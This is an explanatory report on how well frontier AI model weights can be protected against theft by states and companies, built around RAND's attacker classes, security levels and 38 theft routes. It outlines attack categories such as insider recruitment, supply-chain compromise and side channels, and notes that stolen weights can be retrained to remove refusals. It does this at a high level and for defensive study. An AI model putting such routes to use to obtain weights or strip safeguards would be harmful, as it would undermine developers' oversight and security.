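# How well trained AI model weights can be protected against states and large companies

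## What are model weights, and why would a state or a company want to take them?

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A chatbot such as Anthropic's Claude consists of a very large set of these numbers and a comparatively short program that multiplies and adds them. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model, even without the developer's permission. Developers of the most capable models therefore mostly keep their weights private, and protecting them has become a branch of computer security that often deals with the threat of theft by governments.

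### What the file contains

A language model is a neural network that converts text into numbers and passes them through many layers of simple units. The weights are the strengths of the connections between these units. They start out random. Developers train the network by having it repeatedly predict what comes next in an enormous body of text and adjusting the weights slightly after each attempt, in the direction that would have improved the prediction. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In a second stage, called post-training, developers adjust the weights again so that the model follows instructions, works through problems in steps and declines certain requests. Because a model's refusals depend partly on its weights, anyone who can change the weights can also change which requests it declines.

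Using outside estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4, the US policy research organisation RAND (2024) estimated that the weights of frontier models (models about as capable as the best in existence at the time) take up terabytes of storage, and it expected them to grow. RAND says the size helps the defender, because a transfer that large is easier to notice or stop. However, an ordinary portable drive can hold several terabytes.

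Running a trained model to get answers from it is called inference. The weights stay fixed while the computer reads the user's text and produces the reply one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and three English words make about four tokens. Most customers send requests through an API, an interface to the developer's servers, and receive only the answers, not the weights. A model has closed weights if its developer offers it only this way, and open weights if the developer has published them for anyone to download. Claude has closed weights, and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has open weights.

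### Expensive to make, cheap to run

RAND argues for protecting weights ahead of an AI company's other secrets because they take far more resources to make than to use. Making them takes computers, data, methods and people who know how to combine them. In 2024 RAND cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. For GPT-4 it also cited the equivalent of thousands of years of computing on a single chip and a rumoured ten terabytes or more of training data. Someone who has the weights can skip all of this and, according to RAND, needs only two other things: hardware for inference, which RAND priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens, and the architecture, which is the design of the network into which the numbers fit. The architecture is not a great obstacle, because it is a small piece of information, many employees have to know it, and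 an attacker might work it out from the structure of the weights.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 cost about $490 million to train and took 246 million chip-hours, or about 28,000 years on one chip. The estimate relies on public statements by xAI that Epoch AI calls vague, so the true cost could be much higher or lower. It is more certain that training costs are rising. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and projected runs of more than a billion dollars by 2027. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth at a factor of 3.5 a year. At that rate, a run one year after Grok 4 and equally close to the frontier would cost about $1.7 billion.

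The cost of the final training run understates what went into a model's weights, because that run is only the last step in developing them. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data, basic research and other work. At two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took about 23% and 12% of R&D computing spending. Someone who steals the weights benefits from all the earlier experiments, including the ones that failed. Sella Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, said in a 2024 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that a thief avoids spending at least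 hundreds of millions of dollars, and probably a lot more once talent and infrastructure are counted.

A theft saves the thief what it would otherwise have spent to reach the same ability, which can often be less than the owner spent. Denain and Wu point out that ideas spread through publications and rumour, that competitors can train on text from frontier models, and that knowing something is possible narrows the search. If so, followers should devote a larger share of their computing to final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from a sample of three companies.

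Running a model costs little per answer but a great deal in bulk. Working from press reports of Anthropic's 2025 accounts, Epoch AI estimates that the company spent $4.1 billion on training models and about $2.7 billion on running them for customers. Stolen weights are therefore the best bargain for a thief who wants to run a modest number of copies for its own purposes, as an intelligence service might, and a much poorer one for a thief who hopes to open a rival service to the public.

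### What the thief gets

The most obvious reason to steal a model's weights is to gain its capabilities, and the size of that gain depends on how far the model is ahead of open-weight models, which anyone can download for free. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, with the gap shrinking. For skill at cyberattack and defence, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026, with GLM-5.3 the best of the open models. A thief who takes a model already on sale therefore gains roughly half a year's lead over open models, and that lead shrinks as new ones appear.

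Unreleased models are worth more than released ones. The Cipher Brief, a US national security publication, argues that China would target them in particular, both future products still in testing and specialised models that power AI research. It predicts that the Chinese military would use them, since the military already uses American models with open weights. This is a reasonable inference about motive from existing behaviour and the models' value, but it is not evidence of any particular operation.

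A stolen copy also frees its holder from the developer's controls. A developer that serves its model through an API can filter and log requests, look for patterns of abuse and close accounts, but it can do none of this when a copy runs on someone else's machines. The copy keeps the refusals added in post-training, but these offer little protection. The evidence comes from open-weight models, whose safeguards people have had years to try to remove. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, analyses of the open-weight ecosystem found many models that users had retrained specifically to do harmful tasks or to disable safeguards. Stolen weights would be no more resistant to such retraining. A government would also gain privacy, because it could put secret material into its own copy without a foreign company seeing its questions.

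Someone who takes a copy of the weights can also learn something about a rival. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that the weights reveal the architecture but not much else about how the developer does its research. Banerjee makes an exception for a model that has learned its developer's secrets, for instance because the company trained it on internal documents. A thief could then get those secrets by asking the model.

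### What the thief does not get

Stealing a model's weights leaves behind most of the know-how used to build it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a companion to the study of weights, says this know-how cannot be isolated in one file because it is spread across source code, documents, conversations, experimental systems and the heads of staff. A brief talk or a glimpse of a screen can give some of it away. Developers also need it to build the next model. RAND notes that across language models from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, nearly a threefold gain each year. A thief with only the weights has one model as it was on the day of the theft, while someone who took the methods could build its successors, and RAND thinks such a loss could hand over years of progress. Weights are easier to protect in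 one respect, because a company can gather them on a few secured servers, which it cannot do with what its engineers know.

A thief who takes the weights does not get the engineers who developed the model either. According to Epoch AI's summary of the study by Cottier and colleagues, research staff accounted for 29–49% of development cost in the models examined, hardware for 47–67%, and energy for 2–6%.

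The main thing a thief would still lack is the computing capacity to serve the public. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI alone was using 10–15% of the world's working AI computing capacity for research, training and inference combined. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company plans to set up its own data centres. Banerjee concludes that a thief who tried to sell access to a stolen model would lose, because the owner would release its best model and use its scale to undercut the thief. Banerjee thinks that stealing an unreleased model with the best performance for its price might let the thief compete, but probably not for long.

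### Four ways of losing control

News reports and policy papers often confuse several different events. In a theft, an outsider, or an insider abusing legitimate access, takes the weights without permission. In a leak by an authorised recipient, the developer gives the weights to a researcher, customer or partner, who breaks a promise by passing them on or putting them online. The developer's own security may have worked in such a case. RAND knows of one or perhaps two irreversible leaks of models that were among the best of their day, and refers to Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral reported in January 2024.

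In an open release, the developer publishes the weights on purpose, to win users, let outsiders study the model or spread the technology beyond a few firms. A competitor can also copy a model's abilities without obtaining its weights, by collecting its answers through the API and training another model on them, which is called distillation. RAND includes "mimicry" of weights in its study alongside theft and copying, which makes sense from the owner's commercial standpoint. The grouping is less helpful for judging defences, because securing a server room doesn't stop a customer from collecting answers. A statistic about "stolen models" that combines theft, open release and distillation is therefore a poor measure of how well weights are protected.

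Securing the original file protects nothing once weights are public, because every copy is equally good. RAND therefore leaves published models out of its study. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people can modify open-weight models arbitrarily, use them without oversight and spread them irreversibly. The developer can release a better version or change the licence, but a licence works only if users honour it, and the developer cannot recall copies already in circulation.

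If model weights leak onto the open internet, anyone can copy them, just as if the owner had released them deliberately. Weights stolen by a state may remain scarce, because a government that has obtained a frontier model has good reason to keep it from its rivals and from criminals. The owner would then still benefit from protecting the weights against everyone else.

### What makes an attacker determined

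Most computer crime is opportunistic. Criminals try many targets and break into the poorly defended ones, so a company can do fairly well by being better defended than others. A determined attacker picks one target and commits money, staff and time until it succeeds or gives up. RAND ranks attackers in five classes, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. At the upper end, it describes dedicated teams that tailor their research to a single organisation. Even the most advanced states mount such operations infrequently.

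The cost of such an attack is hard to estimate. RAND argues that a state has usually already paid for its tools, people and infrastructure and will reuse them many times, so attacking one more target costs it far less than the full price. RAND therefore objects to the common practice among security specialists of comparing the cost of a break-in with the value of what would be stolen. The same study cites two indications of scale: an FBI director implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers, and North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations. These figures are uncertain, and they describe general capacity rather than interest in AI.

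A rival company can be determined too, but it has to earn money from what it takes. To do that it must sell a product, which sooner or later exposes it to legal action by the model's owner. A single ageing model is also worth less to the company than the methods used to build it, and the company can obtain some of those lawfully by hiring people who know them. A state doesn't need to sell anything or admit that it has a copy. It may want a model only for espionage, weapons or cyber operations, or only to learn how far a competitor has got.

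Companies and states both have money and engineers, but a state can also use spies, put pressure on individuals and, on its own territory, use the police and the courts. RAND mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign government working in secret, but it warns that developers will have a significantly harder time in countries where the intelligence services have a history of using state power at home.

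A company that steals model weights can face lawsuits, its managers can face prosecution, and it can lose access to the markets it hoped to serve. States are largely beyond the reach of these penalties and are restrained instead by the response they expect from other states. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, an agenda from RAND, the security company Irregular and others, consider that restraint weak. They write that the US government generally succeeds in tracing major cyber operations to their source, but has more trouble proving the case in public and has never declared what the consequences of stealing a model would be. An adversary may therefore reasonably judge the risk acceptable. The experts they consulted placed a national deterrence strategy among the ten most important tasks in AI security.

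States and companies can also work together. A government could use its intelligence services to steal the weights, with little risk of punishment, and pass them to a favoured domestic company that has the engineers and data centres needed to use them.

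## How is protection against a determined attacker measured?

Protection of model weights is usually measured on a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND study led by Sella Nevo. The scale has five classes of attacker and five levels of defence, and each level is meant to stop the class with the same number. Other organisations have adopted these terms. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project in which more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, are writing a standard for the highest level.

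### How RAND built the scales

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security, and four more had previously worked at such companies. Six came from national security agencies, six from the security industry, and two specialised in insider threats. RAND also reviewed academic papers, commercial security reports, government documents and press coverage. From these sources it listed 38 routes to the weights, in nine categories ranging from software flaws to bribery. RAND included a route if it found evidence that someone had used it successfully in a real attack. Without such evidence, a route could still be included if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several of them testified to uses that had never become public.

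The experts then scored how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND showed them the provisional scores, collected objections, revised the scores and held workshops where the experts debated them in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND therefore describes the published scores as a "center of mass" of opinion, not as averages. It disregarded experts' views only when the facts contradicted them, for example when someone called a route infeasible for a class of attacker that had already used it several times.

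RAND first assigned each measure that blocks a route to the lowest level of defence whose attackers score above 1 on that route. It then adjusted these assignments in further rounds of consultation, because measures interact and a good system needs some redundancy. RAND says it followed no strict formula at this stage.

### Five classes of operation

RAND calls its scale of attackers operational capacity, or OC. The scale classifies operations, so one government can appear in more than one class, depending on how much it commits to a particular target. RAND defines each class by the largest operation that belongs to it:

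| Class | People | Time | Budget for the operation | What they start with | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited professional security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access | Many hobbyists; experienced hackers who attack at random |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | Many professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority or untargeted work |
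| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with much less skill and money | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; for the insider, significant access | Famous criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, experienced in fields such as hacking, espionage and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure; state resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
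| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access from decades of work, plus the state resources of OC4 | The handful of operations that the most capable states rank highest |

The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. An OC4 operation is defined as having 100 people and a budget of $10 million, or $100,000 per person, which would pay for little beyond their salaries. This definition makes sense only because the state already owns the tools it needs.

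By definition, each class has all the capacities of the classes below it. RAND says the classes mark thresholds on a continuum. The thresholds are unevenly spaced, with the budget rising tenfold from OC3 to OC4 and a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5. A $200 million operation would far exceed what an SL4 system should withstand but fall well short of the worst case for SL5.

### Five levels of defence

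The matching security levels, SL1 to SL5, state what a system should achieve. The definitions differ in how much they promise:

| Level | RAND's wording | Attackers | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | "can likely thwart" | Amateur attempts (OC1) | – |
| SL2 | "can likely thwart most" | Professional opportunistic efforts, of moderate effort or without a particular target (OC2) | – |
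| SL3 | "can likely thwart" | Cybercrime syndicates or insider threats (OC3) | Two |
| SL4 | "can likely thwart most" | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | Four |
| SL5 | "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest (OC5) | Eight |

At the top level, a developer needs only a plausible claim that its system would stop most such operations. RAND doesn't give a probability or a length of time for any of these phrases.

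For each level, RAND also lists a benchmark, the set of measures it estimates is the minimum needed to reach that level. The levels are cumulative, so an SL4 system needs everything on the lists for SL1 to SL3 too. RAND says the benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A company might carry out every measure on the SL3 list badly and fail to stop a criminal gang, or reach the same protection by other means. A company that says it is at SL3 may mean only that it has worked through the list, but RAND uses the level to mean that the company can stop OC3 attackers.

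### What a feasibility score means

A feasibility score is the rough chance that one operation of a given class succeeds with one route against one target. In RAND's table, a score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80%, and 5 means more than 80%. RAND assumes that the target is an average technology company with only the security that is available everywhere, roughly SL1. If a route is a way of defeating a particular defence, RAND assumes that the company also has that defence. Each score is for the most capable attacker in the class. An armed break-in, for example, scores 1 for OC1 to OC3, 2 for OC4 and 4 for OC5.

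None of the 38 routes in the table reaches the top score for OC1 or OC2. Two reach it for OC3, nine for OC4 and 20 for OC5. These counts help compare the attackers, but they don't measure any actual AI company's security, since a frontier developer should be far better protected than the average firm in RAND's example.

RAND also counts an attack as successful if it directly helps the attacker towards the weights, even if several more steps remain before the weights are stolen. If a theft takes three steps in a row and each has a 70% chance of success, the whole attempt succeeds about 34% of the time, provided the steps don't affect one another. But an attacker who fails on one route can try another.

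The percentages are best taken as a ranking. RAND wanted each score to cover whether the weakness exists, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would be willing to, given the cost and risk. A military takeover of the target's premises scores 2 for OC5. Taken literally, that score means the most determined states would succeed in seizing an average technology company by force 20% to 40% of the time. The experts more likely meant that such an attack is conceivable only for OC5. RAND's counts are also inconsistent. In one place it counts eight routes that are feasible only for OC4 or OC5, in another about a dozen, and its table contains nine.

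### Why repeated attempts matter

Each score describes a single operation, so RAND warns that the chance of at least one success is higher when many attempts are likely. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 5% chance per attempt, this first exceeds 50% at the 14th attempt and reaches 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, by the 20th.

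This arithmetic means that even RAND's lowest score can leave a high risk over repeated attempts. A score of 1 covers any chance of success from nearly zero to 20% per attempt. Over 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18% if each has a 1% chance, and almost 99% if each has a 20% chance. The definition of SL4 has the same weakness. If "likely thwart most" means stopping nine operations out of ten, a system that meets the definition would stop all of 20 independent operations only about 12% of the time. The most capable states run more than 100 operations of this class in a year. Although they spread these over many targets, two or three states with a steady interest in one leading AI company could easily run 20 against it within a few years.

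Real attempts are not independent, and the dependence can raise or lower the overall chance of a theft. Suppose all 20 attempts rely on the same flaw, which has a 5% chance of existing. Then the attempts succeed or fail together, and the chance of a theft stays at 5% however often the attacker tries. Now suppose a building has 20 doors, exactly one is unlocked, and the attacker tries each door once. Each door starts with a 5% chance of being the unlocked one, but the attacker is certain to get in. So a 5% chance per attempt can mean an overall chance anywhere from 5% to 100%, and the 64% figure holds for independent attempts.

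After a failed attempt, a determined attacker still has its tools and may have learned a lot about the target. But defenders who notice the attempt may discover those tools and close the gap, which makes the next attempt less likely to succeed and may spoil other operations that depended on the same tools. How much this helps depends on how quickly they notice. According to RAND, most intrusions by state actors and similar groups go undiscovered for years, which gives the attacker the advantage.

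### Independent layers

Because a determined attacker will eventually get past any single defence, RAND requires several independent layers, each of which should hold even if all the others have completely failed. The security team has to test each layer separately and count the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system's security, even if the other layers would have stopped the attack.

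RAND bases the number of layers on what attackers probably have. From SL3 upwards, it assumes that they sometimes have inside access or a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker and the wider security community have not yet found or fixed. With two layers, one such advantage is not enough to break through. OC4 attackers have many zero-days and may be years ahead of public knowledge, so RAND asks for four layers at SL4 and eight at SL5. These numbers come from the same consultation as the other benchmarks, and no calculation shows that SL4 needs four layers rather than three or six.

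Layers of defense help because an attacker must defeat all of them. If an attacker has a 10% chance of defeating each layer and the layers are independent, it has a 1% chance of defeating two layers, a 1 in 10,000 chance of defeating four, and a 1 in 100 million chance of defeating eight. Real systems are far less secure than this because their layers share weaknesses. The same administrator may control several layers, or they may run on chips from one manufacturer. Suppose that in 2% of cases the attacker can defeat every layer at once. Two layers then fail about 3% of the time, and four or eight layers fail about 2% of the time. After the first few, extra layers add almost no protection until someone removes the shared weakness. If a developer reports that it has four layers, this is therefore little evidence of security unless the developer can also say which people, suppliers and components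 they share.

Layers also protect only the route they are on. RAND notes that different kinds of attack can lead to the weights separately, so heavy spending against software attacks does not make up for poor physical security or an employee who can be bribed. If a forgotten copy of the weights sits on a poorly guarded machine, the eight layers around the main copy make no difference. A system is only as secure as its weakest route, and an average over all the routes would overstate its security.

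### Where the experts disagreed

RAND found that experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2, the basic defences against weak attackers. On SL3, some wanted the level slightly higher or lower, and others wanted to add or remove a few measures. They disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Their views ranged from believing that the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker to believing that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

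If the first group is right, a developer that goes beyond SL3 spends a lot of money for no benefit. If the second is right, SL5 does not give the protection it is meant to, and the developer would do better to spend the money preparing for a theft. RAND's levels take a position between the two, and the interviews cannot show that this position is correct.

Among the measures at the highest security levels, experts disagreed most about those that would most harm a company's productivity, collaboration and culture. They disagreed particularly about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company cuts this number drastically, for instance to a few dozen or fewer, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. The experts agreed more about which measures belong at each level than about which ones improve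 security most, so it is hard for a company with a limited budget to know where to begin.

Much of the disagreement seems to reflect what different people have seen. Scores for ordinary computer attacks varied little, while scores for physical intrusion, human spies, compromised suppliers and the more exotic forms of eavesdropping varied a lot. RAND adds that even some senior security experts do not know about certain tools that states have, or assume they are infeasible. RAND's companion study of know-how, which consulted 20 specialists in 2025, found a similar divide. Some participants with a background in conventional cybersecurity questioned whether advanced physical protection was worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence world considered it essential against states. On costly measures in general, participants largely accepted both the need for strong security and its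 expense, but disagreed over whether the protection justified the disruption.

The companion study also found agreement on the two lowest levels. This supports the earlier result less strongly than an independent study would, because RAND kept the same framework, Nevo was again an author, and the participants started from the existing classes and levels.

### Stating the goal as a probability

One way to make the top level less vague is to give it a probability and a time limit. In an online forum discussion of AI safety plans, one participant defined adequate security as a top-priority Chinese effort to steal the weights having an 80 to 90% chance of failing over two years, and took SL5 to mean roughly this. Another participant, who had worked in formal security, replied that no set of measures, including RAND's, could achieve this, and that companies would in any case refuse the ones that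 might help. But the critic had imagined one of the three highest priorities of the entire Chinese state, on a par with the survival of the regime, whereas the first participant meant one of the three most important cyberattacks of the year. After reading RAND's definition of OC5, the critic conceded the difference but still thought it unreasonable to expect anyone to protect a file in daily use against such an effort for two years.

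If the risk is constant, the goal of an 80 to 90% chance that attackers fail over two years implies a 57 to 77% chance over five. Two years may be long enough to protect a single model, though, since a released model's lead over open ones lasts only about half a year. If attackers make 20 independent attempts in those two years, each must have no more than about a 0.5 to 1.1% chance of success to meet the goal. RAND's five-point scale cannot distinguish a 1% chance of success from a 15% chance, because both score 1.

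Nobody has derived the 80 to 90% figure from data. It is useful because people who talk about "state-proof" security then have to say which attacker they mean, how long the protection has to last and how much risk they accept. The critic predicts that the target is out of reach, and a developer could partly test that prediction by letting skilled teams attack its defenses.

### How much weight the yardstick can bear

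The scales rest on expert judgement, which is least well supported for the most capable attackers, where the stakes are highest. More than half of the 32 experts worked or had worked at AI companies, and only six came from national security agencies, where people are most likely to have seen OC5 operations at first hand. Those who have seen such operations can rarely publish what they know. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the great majority of the attacks they knew of by the best-resourced states had never become public. RAND concludes that counting only detected attacks would systematically underestimate these attackers. This is a good reason to ask experts, but the same secrecy prevents outsiders from checking their answers.

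The scale also gives the same level to very different attackers. OC3 includes both a gang of ten professionals with a million dollars and no access, and a lone researcher with no budget who already works with the weights. RAND groups them because defending against either takes a similar investment, and its SL3 list combines the measures against both. A company that has taken half of those measures could be safe from the gang but vulnerable to the researcher, or the reverse, and "nearly SL3" would describe it in either case.

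Large companies fit the scale poorly too. RAND puts industrial spies in OC3, with a budget of up to $1 million. A technology giant could easily spend a hundred times as much, which gives it the budget of an OC4 attacker, but it lacks a state's legal cover and cannot order a telephone company to intercept calls. It therefore falls between OC3 and OC4. A developer that worries mainly about rivals has reason to go beyond SL3 in places, but it may not need the SL4 measures that make sense only against a state.

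The scores are also becoming outdated. They describe what was feasible in 2024, and RAND marked seven of the 38 routes as likely to change very rapidly, including all five that are specific to AI. In a later essay, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to strengthen less well-resourced attackers in particular. RAND defines its classes of attacker largely by how many skilled people they have and how many months those people work. If software can do some of that work, a group with an OC2 budget might mount what the table describes as an OC3 operation, and the levels of defence would need to change accordingly.

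No public test shows that any system meets SL4. Nevo argues that commercial testers cannot reproduce some of the techniques that states use, and proposes that American intelligence and military agencies attack strategically important AI systems every quarter. Such exercises would be very good at finding weaknesses, but they could show little about how secure a system is. If eight quarterly attacks in a row failed, and if they were independent and as skilful as real attacks, the results would show with 95% confidence only that each attack had less than about a 31% chance of success. To show with the same confidence that the chance was below 1%, about 300 attacks in a row would have to fail.

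So far, claims about SL5 have been made without a system that testers could attack to check them. RAND (2024) considered it infeasible at the time to protect models connected to the internet against the most capable attackers, and thought the necessary measures might take five years to develop and deploy. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), however, argues that developers can already build SL5 facilities from proven technology if the facilities only run finished models and their users accept limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. It recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step.

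## By what routes could weights be taken?

RAND lists 38 routes to a model's weights, or attack vectors, in nine categories. The list covers actions that directly help an attacker reach the weights or get them out, but not attacks that would only damage a model, such as tampering with its training data. Attackers have already used the great majority of the 38 against real targets, though not necessarily AI companies.

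### The nine categories

| Category | Routes | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | 4 | The attacker uses a flaw in a program to make a computer carry out the attacker's commands. |
| Stolen credentials | 4 | The attacker gets hold of a real user's password or other proof of identity, or extends the rights of an account already taken. |
| Flaws in the access system | 4 | The mechanism that checks identities or encrypts data has a weakness, which may be accidental or planted. |
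| Ways around the access system | 3 | The main defences don't cover something, for example because of a wrong setting or a spare copy. |
| AI-specific routes | 5 | The attacker exploits machine-learning software, or tries to reproduce a model from its answers. |
| Isolated networks and eavesdropping | 3 | The attacker reaches machines with no internet connection, listens in on communications, or reads the physical traces that computers give off. |
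| Physical entry | 7 | Someone gets to the machines in person. The methods range from deceiving a receptionist to military force. |
| Suppliers | 3 | The attacker compromises equipment, software or a contractor that the company relies on. |
| People | 5 | Someone with access, or with influence over the company, helps the attacker willingly or under pressure. |

Software flaws, stolen credentials and faulty or incomplete access systems account for 15 of the 38 routes, and dealing with them is routine computer security work. According to RAND, researchers and companies reported almost 30,000 critical software flaws in the ten years to mid-2023. A critical rating often means that a stranger could take control of the system. Attackers exploited at least 186 of the flaws discovered in 2022. A developer therefore has to assume that some of its software is open to attack at any given time.

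Many of these routes need little skill. In RAND's 2026 study of know-how, experts judged that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords and incorrect settings or deceive staff, because these methods depend on the defender's mistakes, which can also expose weights.

The experts' main point of agreement about the AI-specific routes was that nobody knows how feasible they are. One concern is the software that developers use to train and run models. Nevo told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that this software was less secure than other kinds, partly because the whole industry was rushing to get products to market.

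Of the 38 routes, 18 involve buildings, suppliers, people or the physical behaviour of machines. A computer leaks information through its heat, its power use and the time it takes to finish a task. Specialists call such a leak a side channel. A computer disconnected from the internet still draws power, so it can still leak information this way. RAND also cites a collection of more than 20,000 publicly reported data breaches in the United States, almost 12% of which had some physical element, although the collection may define "physical" differently from RAND.

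A single compromised supplier can expose many customers at once. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, updates to one company's software gave the attackers hidden access to about 18,000 organisations, and they exploited it in more than 200. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would probably take years, though developers could make some other improvements quickly.

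### One weak route is enough

One weak route can keep the risk of theft high even when the others are well defended. Suppose that an attacker tries one route from each of the nine categories and that the attempts are independent. Eight attempts each have a 1% chance of success, and the ninth, bribery, has a 30% chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁸ × 0.7, or about 35%. Making the eight strong defences perfect would reduce the risk only to 30%, while halving the chance that bribery works would reduce it to about 22%.

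A forgotten copy of the weights is a weakness of this kind, and AI companies have many reasons to make copies. RAND lists five settings in which a developer may have to protect a model: training, research on the trained model, the company's internal use, the public API, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises. Each setting has its own machines and staff, and a company cannot know how well it protects its weights unless it can list every copy. Companies can also expose very large files by mistake, as Microsoft's AI researchers did with 38 terabytes of confidential data in an incident that came to light in 2023.

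Some defences cover several routes. RAND points out that measures against dishonest employees also hinder an outsider posing as an employee. But those measures would not stop soldiers from carrying the machines away.

### What sets states apart

RAND judges eight of the routes infeasible for amateurs, professional hackers and criminal syndicates (OC1 to OC3) but feasible for leading states and similar institutions (OC4 or OC5). Armed break-in and military takeover are the clearest examples. "Infeasible" allows for exceptions, such as the robbers RAND mentions who broke into a Chicago data centre, incapacitated the guard and took servers worth thousands of dollars. Still, a company that prepares only for criminals has little reason to guard against these eight routes, and RAND suspects that many companies have not considered them.

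States also have institutions that no criminal group can match. Nevo said that Chinese rules require any researcher or organisation with a presence in China to report the software flaws it finds to the government, with severe penalties for telling almost anyone else, and that the government then passes the flaws to its own hackers. A state can also own the supplier. The CIA and German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and for decades read the secret messages of dozens of countries that used its products.

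States can save a lot of money by reusing their tools. RAND gives the example of a web browser exploit that costs $500,000 to buy or develop. A criminal who uses it once has to recover the full cost from one victim, while a state that uses it in 50 operations spends $10,000 on each. The state has also already spent the money by the time it considers attacking an AI company.

Each time a state reuses an attack tool, it mainly risks losing the tool because the defender notices. If an attack has a 10% chance of exposing a tool that costs $500,000 to replace, the expected loss is $50,000. A company can therefore make itself more expensive to attack by getting better at detecting attacks, even if it cannot prevent them all. For the same reason, a state will save its best tools for the targets it values most, and an unreleased frontier model could well be one of them.

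US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, according to documents described in a 2013 *Washington Post* report that RAND cites. RAND assumes that capable states also have methods unknown to security specialists, so the 38 routes are best read as a minimum. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that AI developers lack the access governments have to classified intelligence about attackers.

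### People as a route

RAND's experts disagreed over side channels, physical entry and human spies, but they came to agree that insiders are a significant source of risk and that companies should put a lot of effort into reducing it. In the 2026 study, experts consistently ranked human intelligence, the use of people as sources or helpers, as the most serious threat. That finding applies less strongly to weights than to know-how, because a person can't memorize several terabytes of numbers.

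An attacker can recruit an employee through money, a grievance or a belief. Most employees would refuse a foreign spy who openly asked them to betray their company, and some would report it. But RAND says that recruiters can hide whom they work for and what they want, and present the request as something the employee already favours. Loyalty to the company is therefore weaker protection than it seems, because someone who would never knowingly help a foreign government might help what looks like a campaign for openness.

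Pressure can work even on an employee who doesn't agree with the people applying it. Criminals can threaten violence, and a state can also threaten prison or go after relatives within its reach. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors before its stock market listing in November 2026 that state-backed actors and competitors might pressure its staff.

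A patient attacker can also place its own people in the company as job candidates. This is expensive, but a state can spread the cost because many organisations look for similar qualifications, so it can train agents long before it chooses a target. Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more to do so. This is good evidence that false applicants exist, but weaker evidence of attempts on the weights, since someone may use a false identity just to earn a salary. Insiders may also be after something other than weights. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that an alleged attempt to make secret recordings at OpenAI led researchers to call for tighter limits on employees' access to sensitive information.

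Attackers can also gain access through a company's investors, donors or executives, whom background checks on ordinary staff do not cover. An investor or donor may offer money on innocent terms and later use the company's dependence on it to demand access, or may promote a collaboration that gives a third party legitimate access. In some cases an executive knowingly sells access.

Nevo argued in the 80,000 Hours interview that even a small trusted group is risky. In Nevo's example, 50 employees can read the full weights, and the head of the company is 98% confident in each of them. The chance that all 50 are trustworthy is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of at least one leak. Nevo doubted that any chief executive knows 50 people well enough to be that confident in them.

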